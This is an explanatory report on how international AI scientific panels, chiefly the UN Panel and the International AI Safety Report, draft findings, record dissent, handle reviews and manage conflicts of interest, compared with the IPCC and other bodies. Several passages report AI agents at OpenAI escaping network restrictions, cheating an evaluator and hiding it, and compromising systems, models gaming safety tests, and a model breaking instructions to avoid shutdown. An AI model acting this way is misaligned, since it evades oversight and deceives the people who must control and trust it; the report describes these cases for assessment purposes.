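# How international scientific panels on advanced AI should structure reports and handle dissent

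## The AI panels that exist and why their members disagree

International scientific panels on artificial intelligence (AI) are groups of experts who read the research on what AI systems can do and what harm they may cause, and report on it to governments. Two of them are global. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Panel) has 40 members, whom the United Nations General Assembly appointed in February 2026. More than 30 writers produce the older International AI Safety Report under a single chair, the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, with advice from nominees of 29 governments and three international organisations.

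Both bodies describe the evidence for governments but don't make rules. Most governments have little means of checking that description. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) found in its preliminary report of July 2026 that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the technical expertise to assess the most capable models. A minister who reads that experts agree or are split on something will usually have to take the panel's word for it. How a panel reports disagreements among its members therefore matters a good deal, and there are many such disagreements about AI.

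### The UN Panel

The UN's scientific panel on AI began as a proposal in *Governing AI for Humanity*, the final report of the High-level Advisory Body on AI, a temporary expert group that Secretary-General António Guterres convened in 2023. *Governing AI for Humanity* also proposed a global dialogue among governments to accompany the standing panel. Member states took up both proposals in the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, and the General Assembly established the panel and the dialogue on 26 August 2025 through resolution 79/325, which it adopted by consensus.

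In its resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the UN General Assembly asks for one summary report a year on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, along with thematic briefs on single issues when members see a need. The report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", which means members may tell governments what the evidence shows about a safeguard but not that they should adopt it. The mandate excludes military uses of AI.

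Members serve for three years in a personal capacity, representing neither a government nor an employer. The Assembly allowed no more than two members of the same nationality or affiliation, barred UN employees, and required members to disclose financial, professional and personal interests at nomination and throughout their terms. The members elect two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country.

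An open call in the autumn of 2025 for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries, according to the panel's *FAQ*. Guterres recommended 40 names and the General Assembly voted to appoint them. Their terms run from 12 February 2026 to 11 February 2029 (Minkara, 2026). The 19 women and 21 men come from 37 countries, including Russia, Iran and Israel. China, Germany and the United States have two members each. Some members work in the industry they assess, including Joëlle Barral, the French member, who is an executive at Google DeepMind.

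At their first meeting, on 3 March 2026, the members elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Philippine journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as co-chairs. The panel then had four months to write a report before governments were due in Geneva on 6 and 7 July for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The members published it on 1 July and called it preliminary. According to the web page of the UN Panel's *Preliminary Report*, the next annual report will go to the second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027. In the meantime the panel has issued one thematic brief, on 21 September 2026, about AI agents that broke out of a test at OpenAI. The UN does not review or approve any of these findings, though the General Assembly may decide in 2027 whether the panel's mandate continues.

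### The International AI Safety Report

In November 2023, governments met at Bletchley Park in England for the first AI Safety Summit. The British government announced a report there on the science of advanced AI safety. It commissioned Bengio to chair the report (UK government notice, *International AI Safety Report*, 2024). An interim version came out in May 2024 and the first full edition in January 2025.

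Before the year was over, the writers had found a yearly report too slow. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, by Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, introduced the first of two shorter "Key Updates" for that reason. Bengio and 68 co-authors published the second, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), in November. It covers technical safeguards and risk management. The second full edition, the most recent, came out on 3 February 2026, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026).

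That edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), has two lead writers, Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl, a few chapter leads, and a larger writing group from universities, think tanks and AI safety organisations. It also has an Expert Advisory Panel, to which 29 nations, the UN, the European Union and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) each nominated one representative. The nominees give the chair technical feedback, but the chair keeps ultimate responsibility for the text. China is among the nominating states but the United States is not, although American and Chinese companies develop almost all the leading models and many of the writers work at American institutions.

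The two bodies have roughly divided the subject between them. The UN Panel covers both benefits and risks, in seven domains that range from science and health to child safety. Partly to complement the UN Panel, Bengio and colleagues narrowed the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report to "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They dropped the 2025 edition's coverage of bias, environmental impact, privacy and copyright. Neither body makes policy recommendations.

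The bodies also share people. Bengio leads one and co-leads the other. Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, both members of the UN Panel, were senior advisers to the 2026 International AI Safety Report, and Balaraman Ravindran, another member, co-authored the November 2025 update. Agreement between the two reports is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two groups with no members in common.

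### What a scientific assessment is

Both bodies produce scientific assessments, which are reports for policymakers in which appointed experts judge what existing research shows. The incident behind the September brief illustrates how these differ from related kinds of document.

Between May and July 2026, AI agents (systems that plan and act towards a goal with little supervision) got past network restrictions during cybersecurity training and evaluations at OpenAI. They communicated across test runs that were supposed to stay separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it, and compromised parts of the systems at OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No human directed the individual steps.

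METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated what had happened. This was research, in which investigators pick a question, gather observations and take responsibility for their own analysis. In *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI judged what METR's investigation, the two companies' disclosures and the wider literature support when taken together. They collected no observations of their own.

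A regulator with the same evidence would have to decide, for instance, whether OpenAI had broken a rule and what it must now change. That decision would bind the company, and the regulator would have to make it even if the science were unsettled. A policy recommendation, such as that governments should make incident reports compulsory, also requires a view about which burdens are worth bearing and who should bear them. The UN Panel reviewed how aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity manage comparable risks, but presented their practices as options for decision-makers rather than recommending them.

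Unlike regulators, assessment writers can therefore report that the evidence does not settle a question, or that competent people read it differently, and still have done their job. The UN Panel sees its own task this way and describes its mandate as "to document international scientific consensus and disagreements". That phrase is not in the General Assembly's resolution, which refers to synthesising and analysing existing research. The panel's members interpreted this as including a duty to record disagreement.

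Assessing and recommending are sometimes hard to separate, because choosing which options to describe and which harms to put first matters to governments. Tony Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments need assessments attuned to political realities, while scientists need freedom from political influence. He describes the balance between these needs as fragile and says institutions that fail to keep it lose their authority.

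### Consensus, majority and dissent

A hypothetical panel of ten is drafting a report that includes the sentence "By 2030, AI agents will carry out month-long research projects without supervision." Eight members accept the sentence, but two, Osei and Lind, do not.

If the chair changes "will" to "may" and Osei and Lind drop their objections, the panel has reached *consensus*, meaning it has adopted a text to which no member still formally objects. Lind may still think the sentence is too bold, because consensus does not require every member to believe every line. The UN Panel's July report has a disclaimer to that effect.

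Suppose instead that Osei and Lind keep objecting. If the panel's rules let it adopt a text over an objection, the other eight can publish a *majority report*. The panel's *decision rule* is the level of agreement that a finding needs, whether unanimity, two thirds or a simple majority. If Osei and Lind write a paragraph on why they reject the sentence, and the panel publishes it with the report as a footnote, an appendix or a separate text, that paragraph is a *minority opinion*. It is *attributed dissent* if it carries their names, and *unattributed* if readers learn only that "two members disagreed". The procedures of the International AI Safety Report allow for noting dissenting views of this kind.

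"Scientific consensus" means broad agreement among the researchers in a field, most of whom sit on no panel, and it is easily confused with consensus among a panel's members. The ten members could all agree that the field is split over 2030, and the panel would then have reached consensus that there is no scientific consensus. A field may also largely agree while one or two panel members hold out. Readers need to know whether a report is describing the panel or the field, because the two kinds of disagreement should be presented differently.

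### Why experts on AI disagree so much

At a public session in February 2026, Bengio was asked how science and policy meet in practice. He answered that AI scientists, "maybe unlike in the case of climate", do not always agree on what to expect, or even on how to interpret the existing science. Digital Watch's *Why science metters in global AI governance* (2026) has the transcript. This is one well-placed participant's hedged impression, but the reports themselves support both points.

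Experts disagree about how fast AI will improve, and the range of their opinions has hardly narrowed despite plenty of new data. In the interim report of May 2024, according to the UK government's summary, experts variously supported the possibility of slow, rapid or extremely rapid progress. Twenty-one months later, Bengio and colleagues wrote that progress between then and 2030 could plausibly slow or plateau, continue at current rates, or accelerate dramatically. They also reported that coding agents had gone within a year from reliably completing some tasks that take a programmer under ten minutes to some that take about half an hour.

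Members disagree about future AI progress because it depends on events that past data don't contain. Progress will slow if training data or energy runs short, and accelerate if AI systems begin to speed up AI research. The trend so far is compatible with either, so two people can accept all the same measurements and still make opposite forecasts.

Even people who simply extend the current trend get different dates from it. The UN Panel cites a finding that the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. Going from half-hour tasks to tasks that take a 40-hour working week, which are 80 times as long, requires about 6.3 doublings (log₂ 80 ≈ 6.3). That would take about 25 months at the faster rate and 44 at the slower one, a difference of more than a year and a half even if the trend holds.

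Climate scientists also forecast beyond their data. Bengio compared AI with climate tipping points, where past evidence is too thin to be sure that a given one will occur. He said much of the subject of AI is like this, because nobody has experience of machines that might be smarter than people.

Panel members also disagree about evidence that already exists, partly because companies hold much of it. For the September brief, the UN Panel depended on what OpenAI and Hugging Face chose to disclose, together with METR's investigation. Bengio and colleagues likewise draw on AI companies' own security analyses for evidence on the use of AI in real cyberattacks. Outside scientists cannot rerun OpenAI's evaluation, so how much a panel member believes a finding depends partly on how much that member trusts the company. A DeepMind executive and an academic from a country without a large AI industry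 may reasonably differ on this. Even insiders have incomplete evidence because, according to the UN Panel, no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to identify every emerging pattern.

Journals do not fill the gap in time. Bengio said in February that studies involving people take months and that the systems change while the researchers are still at work. The agents' activity at OpenAI ended in July, and the UN Panel published its brief in September. If the members had insisted on peer-reviewed accounts of the incident, they would have had almost nothing to assess. A panel on AI has to decide, without a settled convention, how much weight to give a company's disclosure or an unreviewed manuscript. Members from medicine, where peer review carries great weight, would probably discount such sources more than members from machine learning, where researchers routinely read and cite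 work before a journal has accepted it.

The tests are also in dispute. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. A good score on a safety test may therefore mean either that the model is safe or that it recognised the test, and the score alone is not enough to determine which. The OpenAI incident can also be read in two ways. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), a press release from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, gives as the "default interpretation" that people overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. It then sets out a graver concern, that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and conceal what they do. The panel did not choose between the two readings. Tighter security would address the first but would do much less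 about the second, which concerns how companies train the agents.

Members also come from disciplines with different standards of evidence. The UN Panel mixes technical researchers with specialists in policy, ethics and social impact, and has a journalist as co-chair. The senior advisers to the International AI Safety Report include the economist Daron Acemoglu as well as the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. An engineer may be impressed by a laboratory demonstration that a model will break its instructions to avoid a shutdown, while an economist may ask how often this happens outside the laboratory. Geography also affects how members judge evidence. Ravindran, who teaches in Madras, complained at the February session that the stories about AI's social effects all come from the West, and asked what is happening in India. If the studies come from a handful of rich countries,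 members from elsewhere have good reason to doubt that the findings apply to their own countries.

More data would not settle some disputes, because they concern values. One such dispute is over what a definition of AI is for. In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) criticizes the UN Panel's July report for defining AI systems as "machine systems that, broadly speaking, perceive, learn and act". Salvaggio objects that this leaves out the people who design and train the systems, even more than the earlier definitions of the OECD and the EU's AI Act did, and that policies built on the definition will overlook them too. The panel's defenders could reply that a definition has to say what a thing is, and that responsibility belongs in the findings, where, as Salvaggio acknowledges, the panel does trace harm to design and deployment decisions.

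How much weight to give an unproven catastrophe is a similar question. Bengio holds that policymakers should pay attention to a very severe risk even when the only evidence is clues. On 21 September, the day the UN Panel released its brief, reporters asked members about a former Anthropic employee's claim that AI developers believe the technology could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Barral replied that "investing in fear is not that helpful" and asked for investment in the science (The Straits Times, *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks*). At the same event, Bengio separated what scientists know about the risks from what they can only "plausibly extrapolate", and said the remaining disagreement among experts is about the extrapolation.

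## Who decides what a report says

When experts disagree about a sentence, somebody has to choose its wording. In the hypothetical panel of ten, Osei and Lind objected to the claim that AI agents "will" carry out month-long research projects by 2030. A chair with final authority over the text could side with them against the other eight. The ten could also drop the sentence to avoid conflict. If governments had to approve the text, a diplomat might insist on changing the sentence for reasons that have little to do with science.

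Three existing bodies and one detailed proposal for the UN show four ways of dividing up this power.

| Body or proposal | Who drafts | Who may change the text | Who has the last word |
|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | Writers whom the chair picks | The chair, after comments from governments' nominees | The chair |
| UN Panel | The 40 members, with help from editing staff | The members | The members together |
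| Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), summary for policymakers | Scientists | Government delegates, line by line | Governments, by consensus |
| Oxford proposal for a UN panel | A committee of 15 to 20 experts | A council of 40 states, by two thirds | The council, by two thirds if consensus fails |

### A chair decides after taking advice

In February 2024, the UK government published a short set of principles and procedures for the first International AI Safety Report. The document, *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), gives the chair "final decision-making authority" over the report's scope, the membership of the writing group and the content, including the wording of the final version.

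The chair picks the writers and a group of senior advisers, and the writers produce a draft. The Expert Advisory Panel, made up of government nominees, comments on drafts at two or more meetings run by the chair. A secretariat collects the comments and coordinates the edits. The chair and the secretariat try to bring the nominees to consensus, and if they fail, the chair decides. The nominees then see a near-final version, and any who still disagree may have their view noted in a footnote or an appendix. According to *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024), Ireland's nominee found the general tone of the interim report "excessively negative" and published a brief dissent.

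Governments' nominees can therefore get an objection into the report even when the chair rules against them. Writers have no such right, so one who loses an argument about their chapter depends on the chair's willingness to describe the disagreement. The principles require reports to acknowledge where and why the wider expert community disagrees, so a fair-minded chair would often include the losing view as one position in the field. But the chair judges whether that view is common enough to mention, and also chose the people who might have argued for it.

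A single chair can settle an argument quickly, which suits a report that has to come out every year. Pouget and colleagues were less comfortable with the source of the chair's power, because the British government set the procedures unilaterally and only a few dozen countries took part, most of them rich.

The procedures applied only to the two versions of the first report, and the government planned to review them before any later report. The chair still has ultimate responsibility for the text of the 2026 edition. The 2024 document does not establish whether the nominees still have their right to a footnote.

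### The experts decide together

The 40 members of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI jointly own the text, and the co-chairs, Bengio and Ressa, facilitate the discussions. The members worked out the July 2026 report in one three-day in-person meeting and more than 60 online meetings. In its disclaimer, the Panel claims "full discretion" over what the report includes. Each member has also promised, as a UN "expert on mission", not to seek or accept instructions from any government or other source.

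The people who turn 60 meetings into paragraphs have a good deal of influence over what the report says. Three editors from the United Nations University, the UN's research arm, helped draft the report. According to a note in it, they answer to the panel on substance and language and to their university on administrative matters. They also have to meet the secretariat's deadlines and share their work with it. The note does not cover the nine rapporteurs, who came from other parts of the UN such as UNESCO and the human rights office.

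The panel has been much less clear about how its members settle their differences. The July report represents "a broad consensus", and the members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement" with the findings. Most of this wording comes from the 2024 report of the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, which claimed "a majority consensus". The panel replaced "majority" with "broad" and kept "unilateral", presumably a slip for "unanimous". Readers can't tell from either version whether 39 members accepted a given finding or 25.

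In The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026), Ressa describes a deliberately cautious approach in which the panel included a finding only if it had broad scientific consensus. She may have meant consensus among researchers in the field or among the panel's 40 members. Either way, a claim that a third of the members firmly believe and the rest doubt will probably not appear in the report.

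No government can strike out a sentence under this arrangement, and an expert from a small country has the same formal standing as one from the United States. Any member can therefore object while the text is still open. But the claims a minority wants to make tend to be left out. Osei and Lind can get a bold sentence softened, but a bold sentence that only they want never gets in, and readers can't tell whether it was left out for lack of evidence. The members can avoid this by agreeing to describe a dispute without settling it, as they did in September with the two readings of the OpenAI incident, but nothing they have published obliges them to.

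### Governments approve the summary line by line

The IPCC assesses climate research for governments. Its scientists write a long report and a much shorter summary for policymakers, which representatives of 195 member states then approve line by line. Oweke explains in an article for the Council on Foreign Relations that governments also help earlier, by defining the questions and reviewing the drafts, while the experts remain responsible for assessing the evidence. A plenary of all the member states decides the rules of procedure, including those on conflicts of interest.

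Suppose such a meeting took up the sentence about AI agents in 2030. A delegate whose country's companies sell agents might want to change "will" to "may", because a firm forecast invites regulation. Another delegate, worried about jobs at home, might want to keep "will". The IPCC works by consensus, so neither can outvote the other. They would probably settle on vaguer wording or drop the sentence. The scientists' finding could remain in the full report, where few ministers are likely to look.

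This procedure gives one government's objection much more weight than one scientist's. If an author finds the approved sentence too weak, delegates who did not assess the evidence have overruled her and any other authors who agree with her. Readers of the summary may not know this, because a delegate who has secured weaker wording has no reason to ask for a note of disagreement.

It is hard to say how often governments weaken findings in this way. Pouget and colleagues report that critics have accused the IPCC of making overly optimistic predictions about climate impacts in pursuit of political compromise, but they do not test the accusation. They are more confident about the benefits of close government involvement, which they think makes governments readier to use IPCC findings in national and international policy. A government that has approved a sentence will also find it awkward to dispute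 it in a later negotiation.

Two other bodies give governments a smaller role than the IPCC does. In the Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES), member states scope each assessment and approve its summary, usually in less detail than at the IPCC. The UN Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation (UNSCEAR) lets governments supply data, commission reports and review drafts, but not approve the results. The General Assembly acknowledges UNSCEAR's reports in resolutions, which gives them some official standing. The UN Panel is closer to UNSCEAR than to the IPCC. Pouget and colleagues had advised against the UNSCEAR model for AI. They thought it worked for radiation partly because the science is fairly stable and the committee avoids economic benefits and safety standards, and that neither condition holds for AI.

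### An expert committee under a council of states

While governments were negotiating the UN Panel in the spring of 2025, three researchers linked to Oxford University suggested a compromise between control by scientists and control by governments. The draft resolution then provided for an advisory committee of 40 individuals and an expert committee of 20. In *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) proposed replacing the 40 advisers with 40 member states, which the General Assembly would elect for three-year terms.

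Under Morse and colleagues' plan, four working groups of 15 to 20 specialists would each write a report every six months. One group would cover capabilities and risks, and the others social and economic impacts, access to the technology, and sustainable development. The expert committee would combine these reports into an annual one, which the committee's members would have to adopt by consensus. To make consensus easier, Morse and colleagues wanted a norm of including "all credible positions on an issue", so that members would not have to agree on which position was right.

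The council of states would then receive the experts' text, which it could amend only if two thirds of its members, or 27 of the 40, voted to do so. A state that could not gather the votes could attach a dissenting footnote, much as a country can join a treaty with a reservation about one paragraph. The council would then approve the whole report, by consensus if possible and otherwise by the same two-thirds majority. Companies and civil society organisations would each have an advisory council, which could add its own footnote if its members were unanimous.

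Unlike at the IPCC, a single government thus couldn't weaken the text, but readers would see its objection and know who made it. That seems clearly better for anyone trying to work out who disagrees with what. Morse and colleagues give the experts no matching right to add a footnote saying that the evidence supports the original version if 27 states rewrite a finding. The council would also approve the slate of experts. Morse and colleagues openly want some "indirect political influence", which they expect to make governments take the panel's work more seriously.

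"All credible positions" also protects minority views less than it seems to, because the committee would decide which positions are credible. If two members thought AI progress was about to stall, the report might include their view as one of several, or their colleagues might rule it out as not credible.

The General Assembly did not adopt the plan. Its August 2025 resolution created one body of 40 individuals and no council of states. Oweke recalls that the bloc of developing countries wanted governments to have a loose role in guiding the panel's administration and governance, and more say in nominations. Rich countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. The model most like the IPCC was therefore rejected for political as well as scientific reasons.

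### Government buy-in against diluted findings

In August 2024, Pouget and colleagues had proposed a different solution, which was to produce two reports. They concluded that no single institution could be fast and rigorous and also win the support of governments everywhere. Their paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, had 24 authors and drew on an expert workshop that Carnegie held with Oxford's AI Governance Initiative.

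The UN would produce the first. It would cover a broad range of AI's benefits and risks over a cycle of several years, and scientists and governments would write it together, roughly as they do at the IPCC. The second would come out at least once a year and deal only with the risks of advanced AI. Independent academics would have editorial control of it, and governments might do no more than endorse the list of questions. Pouget and colleagues considered three hosts for the second report:

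- the network of government AI safety institutes, which has relevant expertise but few member countries;
- the OECD, which is experienced but has a reputation as a club of rich nations;
- the International Science Council, a non-governmental body that is more independent but often depends on funding for individual projects.

The UN could formally request the yearly report as an input to its own report, and the two could share advisers. Neither report should have to be delayed for the other or changed to match its findings.

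The reasoning behind this split is that political bargaining does the most damage where the science is least certain. Pouget and colleagues give the example of assigning likelihoods to future scenarios. Delegates can't change a well-measured quantity much without embarrassing themselves, but they can always argue that a forecast is too gloomy. Experts on AI disagree most about forecasts, so if that reasoning is right, line-by-line approval would weaken an AI report in the passages where governments most need to know what scientists think. In a policy brief on scientific consensus bodies, United Nations University (2025) makes the related argument that keeping assessment separate from regulation preserves scientific credibility. Governments partly give up that separation when they approve the wording of an assessment and later base regulation on it.

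Approval is also slow. The IPCC process typically takes five to seven years, though much of that is spent assessing the literature and reviewing drafts. A cycle that started when ChatGPT came out in late 2022 would end between late 2027 and late 2029. Morse and colleagues thought a two-thirds vote could fit into a one-year cycle, but nobody has tried such a vote on an AI report.

The case for government approval rests largely on the IPCC's influence, but approval does not guarantee influence. States also approve IPBES's summaries, yet a 2019 review found that IPBES needed to do more to feed into policy, according to Pouget and colleagues. UNSCEAR's reports have standing without government approval, though its field is less contested. Pouget and colleagues also value the negotiation itself, because the officials who take part go on to work on AI policy at home and in other forums. That benefit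 is plausible, but a panel could get some of it by discussing drafts with governments without letting them change the text.

Pouget and colleagues had in mind one report led by scientists and another that states would help write. The scientist-led report on advanced AI continued, but the UN set up a second scientist-led body instead of one in which states share the writing. Pouget and colleagues had warned that a purely scientist-led process at the UN might dilute the content on AI risks and lose the legitimacy that comes from involving every state. The concern about dilution looks wrong so far, since critics of the July report complain that it puts too much emphasis on frontier AI and catastrophe. The question of legitimacy is still open because governments have had only a few months to use or ignore the panel's findings.

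### The UN Panel's rules and its members' interests

Governments do not approve the UN Panel's text, so the panel depends on readers believing that its members reached their findings properly and independently. A week after the July report came out, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden argued in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) that the panel had given readers too little reason to believe this. They objected that the report does not explain how members decide its content when they cannot agree, and they found no declarations of members' interests. The panel names its donors, which are the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, but gives no amounts or conditions.

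Tucker and colleagues stress that none of this is evidence that anyone has captured the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Dignum served on the advisory body that proposed the panel and is hardly a hostile outsider. They call it unclear whether states can filter the panel's findings, but the panel's FAQ rules out UN review or approval, and members claimed full discretion over the July text. Their complaint about the missing decision rule is much harder to answer, since the panel has offered only "broad consensus".

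The governments that created the panel are partly to blame. Oweke writes that they could not agree on detailed principles and settled for a vague resolution, which does not say how the panel should make its rules of procedure. The co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs must write those rules and also apply them. The European Union (2025) was more specific about the scientific panel that supports its AI Act. Members of that panel adopt their rules by simple majority and review them at least every two years. The rules must cover voting, including the "silence procedure", in which a text passes if nobody objects before a deadline. But the EU panel can adopt only rules that its secretariat has proposed and agreed to, which gives officials a power over procedure that the UN's experts do not have to accept.

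The UN secretariat's role is also contentious. According to Oweke, governments wanted it to handle only logistics and did not want to entrust it to the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. That office coordinates it anyway, with staff from other agencies. Tucker and colleagues want a firewall between the scientific work and the office, which has its own policy mandate. The reporting line for the three editors is a first step toward one.

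Panels must also choose between disclosing members' conflicts of interest and excluding people who have them. UN Panel members must disclose their interests, but Tucker and colleagues want the public to see the declarations. Among the practices they describe elsewhere, the European Medicines Agency puts individual members' forms in a searchable database, and the World Health Organization discloses interests ahead of meetings and reports. The IPCC keeps individual disclosures confidential and has a standing committee review them. Tucker and colleagues favour the European Medicines Agency's approach for the UN Panel, together with a committee that could require members to stay out of particular discussions.

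Morse and colleagues proposed a stricter rule that would have excluded from the expert committee anyone whom a company or government currently employs or pays substantial consulting fees, though former employees could still join. The European Union wants its experts to be independent of any provider of AI models or systems. By contrast, four of the UN Panel's 40 members hold their main jobs at large American technology companies, according to Oweke. Such people can help a panel because they know things about unreleased systems that academics don't. Morse and colleagues would have used that knowledge through the industry advisory council and by admitting up to three experts with industry ties to each working group, while keeping them off the committee that writes the main report. That seems better than giving industry employees an equal say over the final wording.

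Neither approach handles intellectual commitments very well. Tucker and colleagues observe that the July report's emphasis on frontier AI mirrors the research agendas of some of the panel's most prominent members. They don't question those members' integrity. A scientist who has spent years warning about a danger will naturally think it important, and no form covers that. Tucker and colleagues suggest that the panel explain how it chose and ranked its topics.

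When the General Assembly appointed the panel's members, Ukraine also expressed concern about a potential conflict of interest involving an expert whom Russia had nominated, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. On 25 September 2026, Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. His investigation for the British newspaper Byline Times had found close ties between the panel and donors who financed OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies whose technology the panel assesses.

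The InterAcademy Partnership's *IAP Policy on Conflicts of Interest*, which governs study panels drawn from the world's science academies, warns that allegations of conflict or bias can undermine reports even from fully competent panels. A conflict of interest does not show that anyone distorted a finding, but a reader who hears that the UN has admitted to conflicts, and who cannot look up any member's declaration, cannot tell a trivial conflict from a serious one.

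The panel does not appear to have published rules of procedure since the criticism in July. Tucker and colleagues asked for a written method that states what counts as consensus and how the panel handles minority positions. They also wanted summaries of its meetings and a fuller account of competing scientific views. They think the panel could do all of this itself. Stronger management of interests and pooled funding would need action from member states and the UN Secretariat.

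## Review and comment before the final report

Governments have no veto over the two global AI reports, but people outside a panel can influence the wording if they see a draft. In a *review round*, a panel sends its draft to people who did not write it, collects their comments by a deadline and revises the text. Reviewers have no vote, but they can catch mistakes or bring in evidence that changes a debate among the panel's members.

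Suppose the hypothetical panel of ten circulates its sentence about AI agents and month-long research projects. A reviewer might reply that the trend behind the forecast comes from software tasks, where success is fairly easy to check, and that research is harder to score. Osei and Lind would then have support from outside the panel. If the other eight kept the sentence anyway, readers would learn of the comment only if the panel published it.

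### Review at the IPCC

The IPCC's review process is elaborate and unusually open. According to an IPCC fact sheet (2024), the authors write a first draft for experts to review. The authors then revise it and send a second draft, along with a first version of the summary for policymakers, to experts and governments at the same time. After another revision, governments comment in writing on the summary alone and then meet to approve it line by line.

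The IPCC's procedures (2013) allow at least six weeks for an expert-only comment round and at least eight when governments take part, unless member states decide otherwise. Working Group II, which covers the impacts of climate change, had three eight-week rounds for the Sixth Assessment Report, the latest complete one. The first opened on 18 October 2019, according to the IPCC's *Review and Scoping process of the Working Group II contribution*, and the last closed on 26 November 2021. Comment periods took up 24 weeks of those roughly 25 months. The authors presumably needed much of the remaining time to rewrite the drafts and take in new research, and the pandemic began partway through the process.

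The IPCC received more than 200,000 comments on the Sixth Assessment Report:

| Part of the report | First draft | Second draft | Final government review | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working Group I (physical science) | 23,462 | 51,387 | 3,158 | 78,007 |
| Working Group II (impacts and adaptation) | 16,348 | 40,293 | 5,777 | 62,418 |
| Working Group III (limiting emissions) | 21,703 | 32,555 | 4,954 | 59,212 |
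| Synthesis Report (one joint round) | – | 6,841 | – | 6,841 |
| All parts | | | | 206,478 |

Authors have to answer every comment on the first and second drafts in writing, which meant about 186,000 replies across the three working groups. According to the *IPCC WGI AR6 Authors Survey Report* (2023), the number of comments rose by more than 260% between the Fourth Assessment Report and the Sixth, and the workload is a heavy burden on authors.

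The volume is high partly because almost anyone with some claim to expertise can take part. For the Fifth Assessment Report, reviewers registered by declaring their own expertise. Pearce (2012) mentions that Anthony Watts, a blogger sceptical of climate science, was shocked when the IPCC accepted him as a reviewer. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The IPCC*, about 2,000 experts reviewed the report and made over 140,000 comments, or roughly 70 each. Open registration makes it hard for critics to complain that the IPCC shut them out, but it also means that authors spend time on comments of little use to them.

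When the IPCC publishes a final report, it also publishes the earlier drafts, the comments and the replies. Some comments lead to changes. Panmao Zhai, a reviewer from China, could not find an assessment of advances in climate theory in the technical summary of Working Group I. In the IPCC's *Second Order Draft Review Comments and Responses*, the authors pointed him to a new list of major updates and a passage on theory. Torbjorn Tornqvist, an American reviewer, asked what had happened to a section on which he had made many comments. In another published IPCC file, the authors replied that the section was out of scope. They had passed relevant material to Working Group II but could not say whether that group had used it. In the same file, Luxembourg thanked the authors for their draft and encouraged them to continue. The total of 206,478 comments therefore includes courtesies as well as objections,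 and it doesn't measure how well reviewers checked the drafts.

The IPCC normally gives each chapter two to four *review editors* to make sure that authors don't brush objections aside. One is usually a member of the bureau that runs the working group, and another is an independent expert. No review editor may be an author or reviewer of the material they oversee. Review editors help find reviewers, check that authors give every substantive comment proper consideration, and see that the chapter reflects genuine differences of view in the literature. Authors must identify competing views that have significant scientific support and give the arguments for them.

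A review editor would help Osei and Lind. An IPCC review editor who thinks a chapter obscures a real dispute can press the authors to describe it. Unlike the chair of the International AI Safety Report, the review editor has no text of their own to defend. But the lead authors remain responsible for the chapter, so the review editor can't write the missing paragraph themselves.

### Confidential review by science academies

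Reviewers may be franker if their comments will stay unpublished. The InterAcademy Council, a multinational group of science academies, used confidential review when it examined the IPCC's procedures. According to the resulting report, *Climate change assessments* (2010), 12 outside experts with varied perspectives read the draft and sent comments to the committee that had written it. The council named the experts in the finished report but kept the draft and the review procedure confidential. It did not ask them to endorse the conclusions, and they did not see the final version before its release.

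Two further scientists acted as monitors: Ralph Cicerone, president of the US National Academy of Sciences, and Kurt Lambeck, a past president of the Australian Academy of Science. They had to establish that the committee had carefully considered every comment, which is close to what a review editor does. Readers have to trust the monitors on this, whereas readers of an IPCC report can look up the comments and responses.

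The council's method was much faster. It formed the committee in late April 2010 and had to deliver a report by 30 August. Experts read the draft, the committee revised it and the monitors checked the result, all within August. The committee acknowledged that it had no time to address some issues. The report was also only about 100 pages long, so a dozen people could read it closely, which they could not do with a full IPCC assessment.

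### The Himalayan glacier error

The IPCC's 2007 assessment report gave a wrong date for the loss of the Himalayan glaciers. PBS's *Review Puts U.N. Climate Panel on the Hot Seat* (2010) connects this error with the heightened scrutiny of the panel's science that followed. In March 2010, Ban Ki-moon, then UN Secretary-General, and Rajendra Pachauri, the IPCC's chair, responded by asking the InterAcademy Council to recommend improvements.

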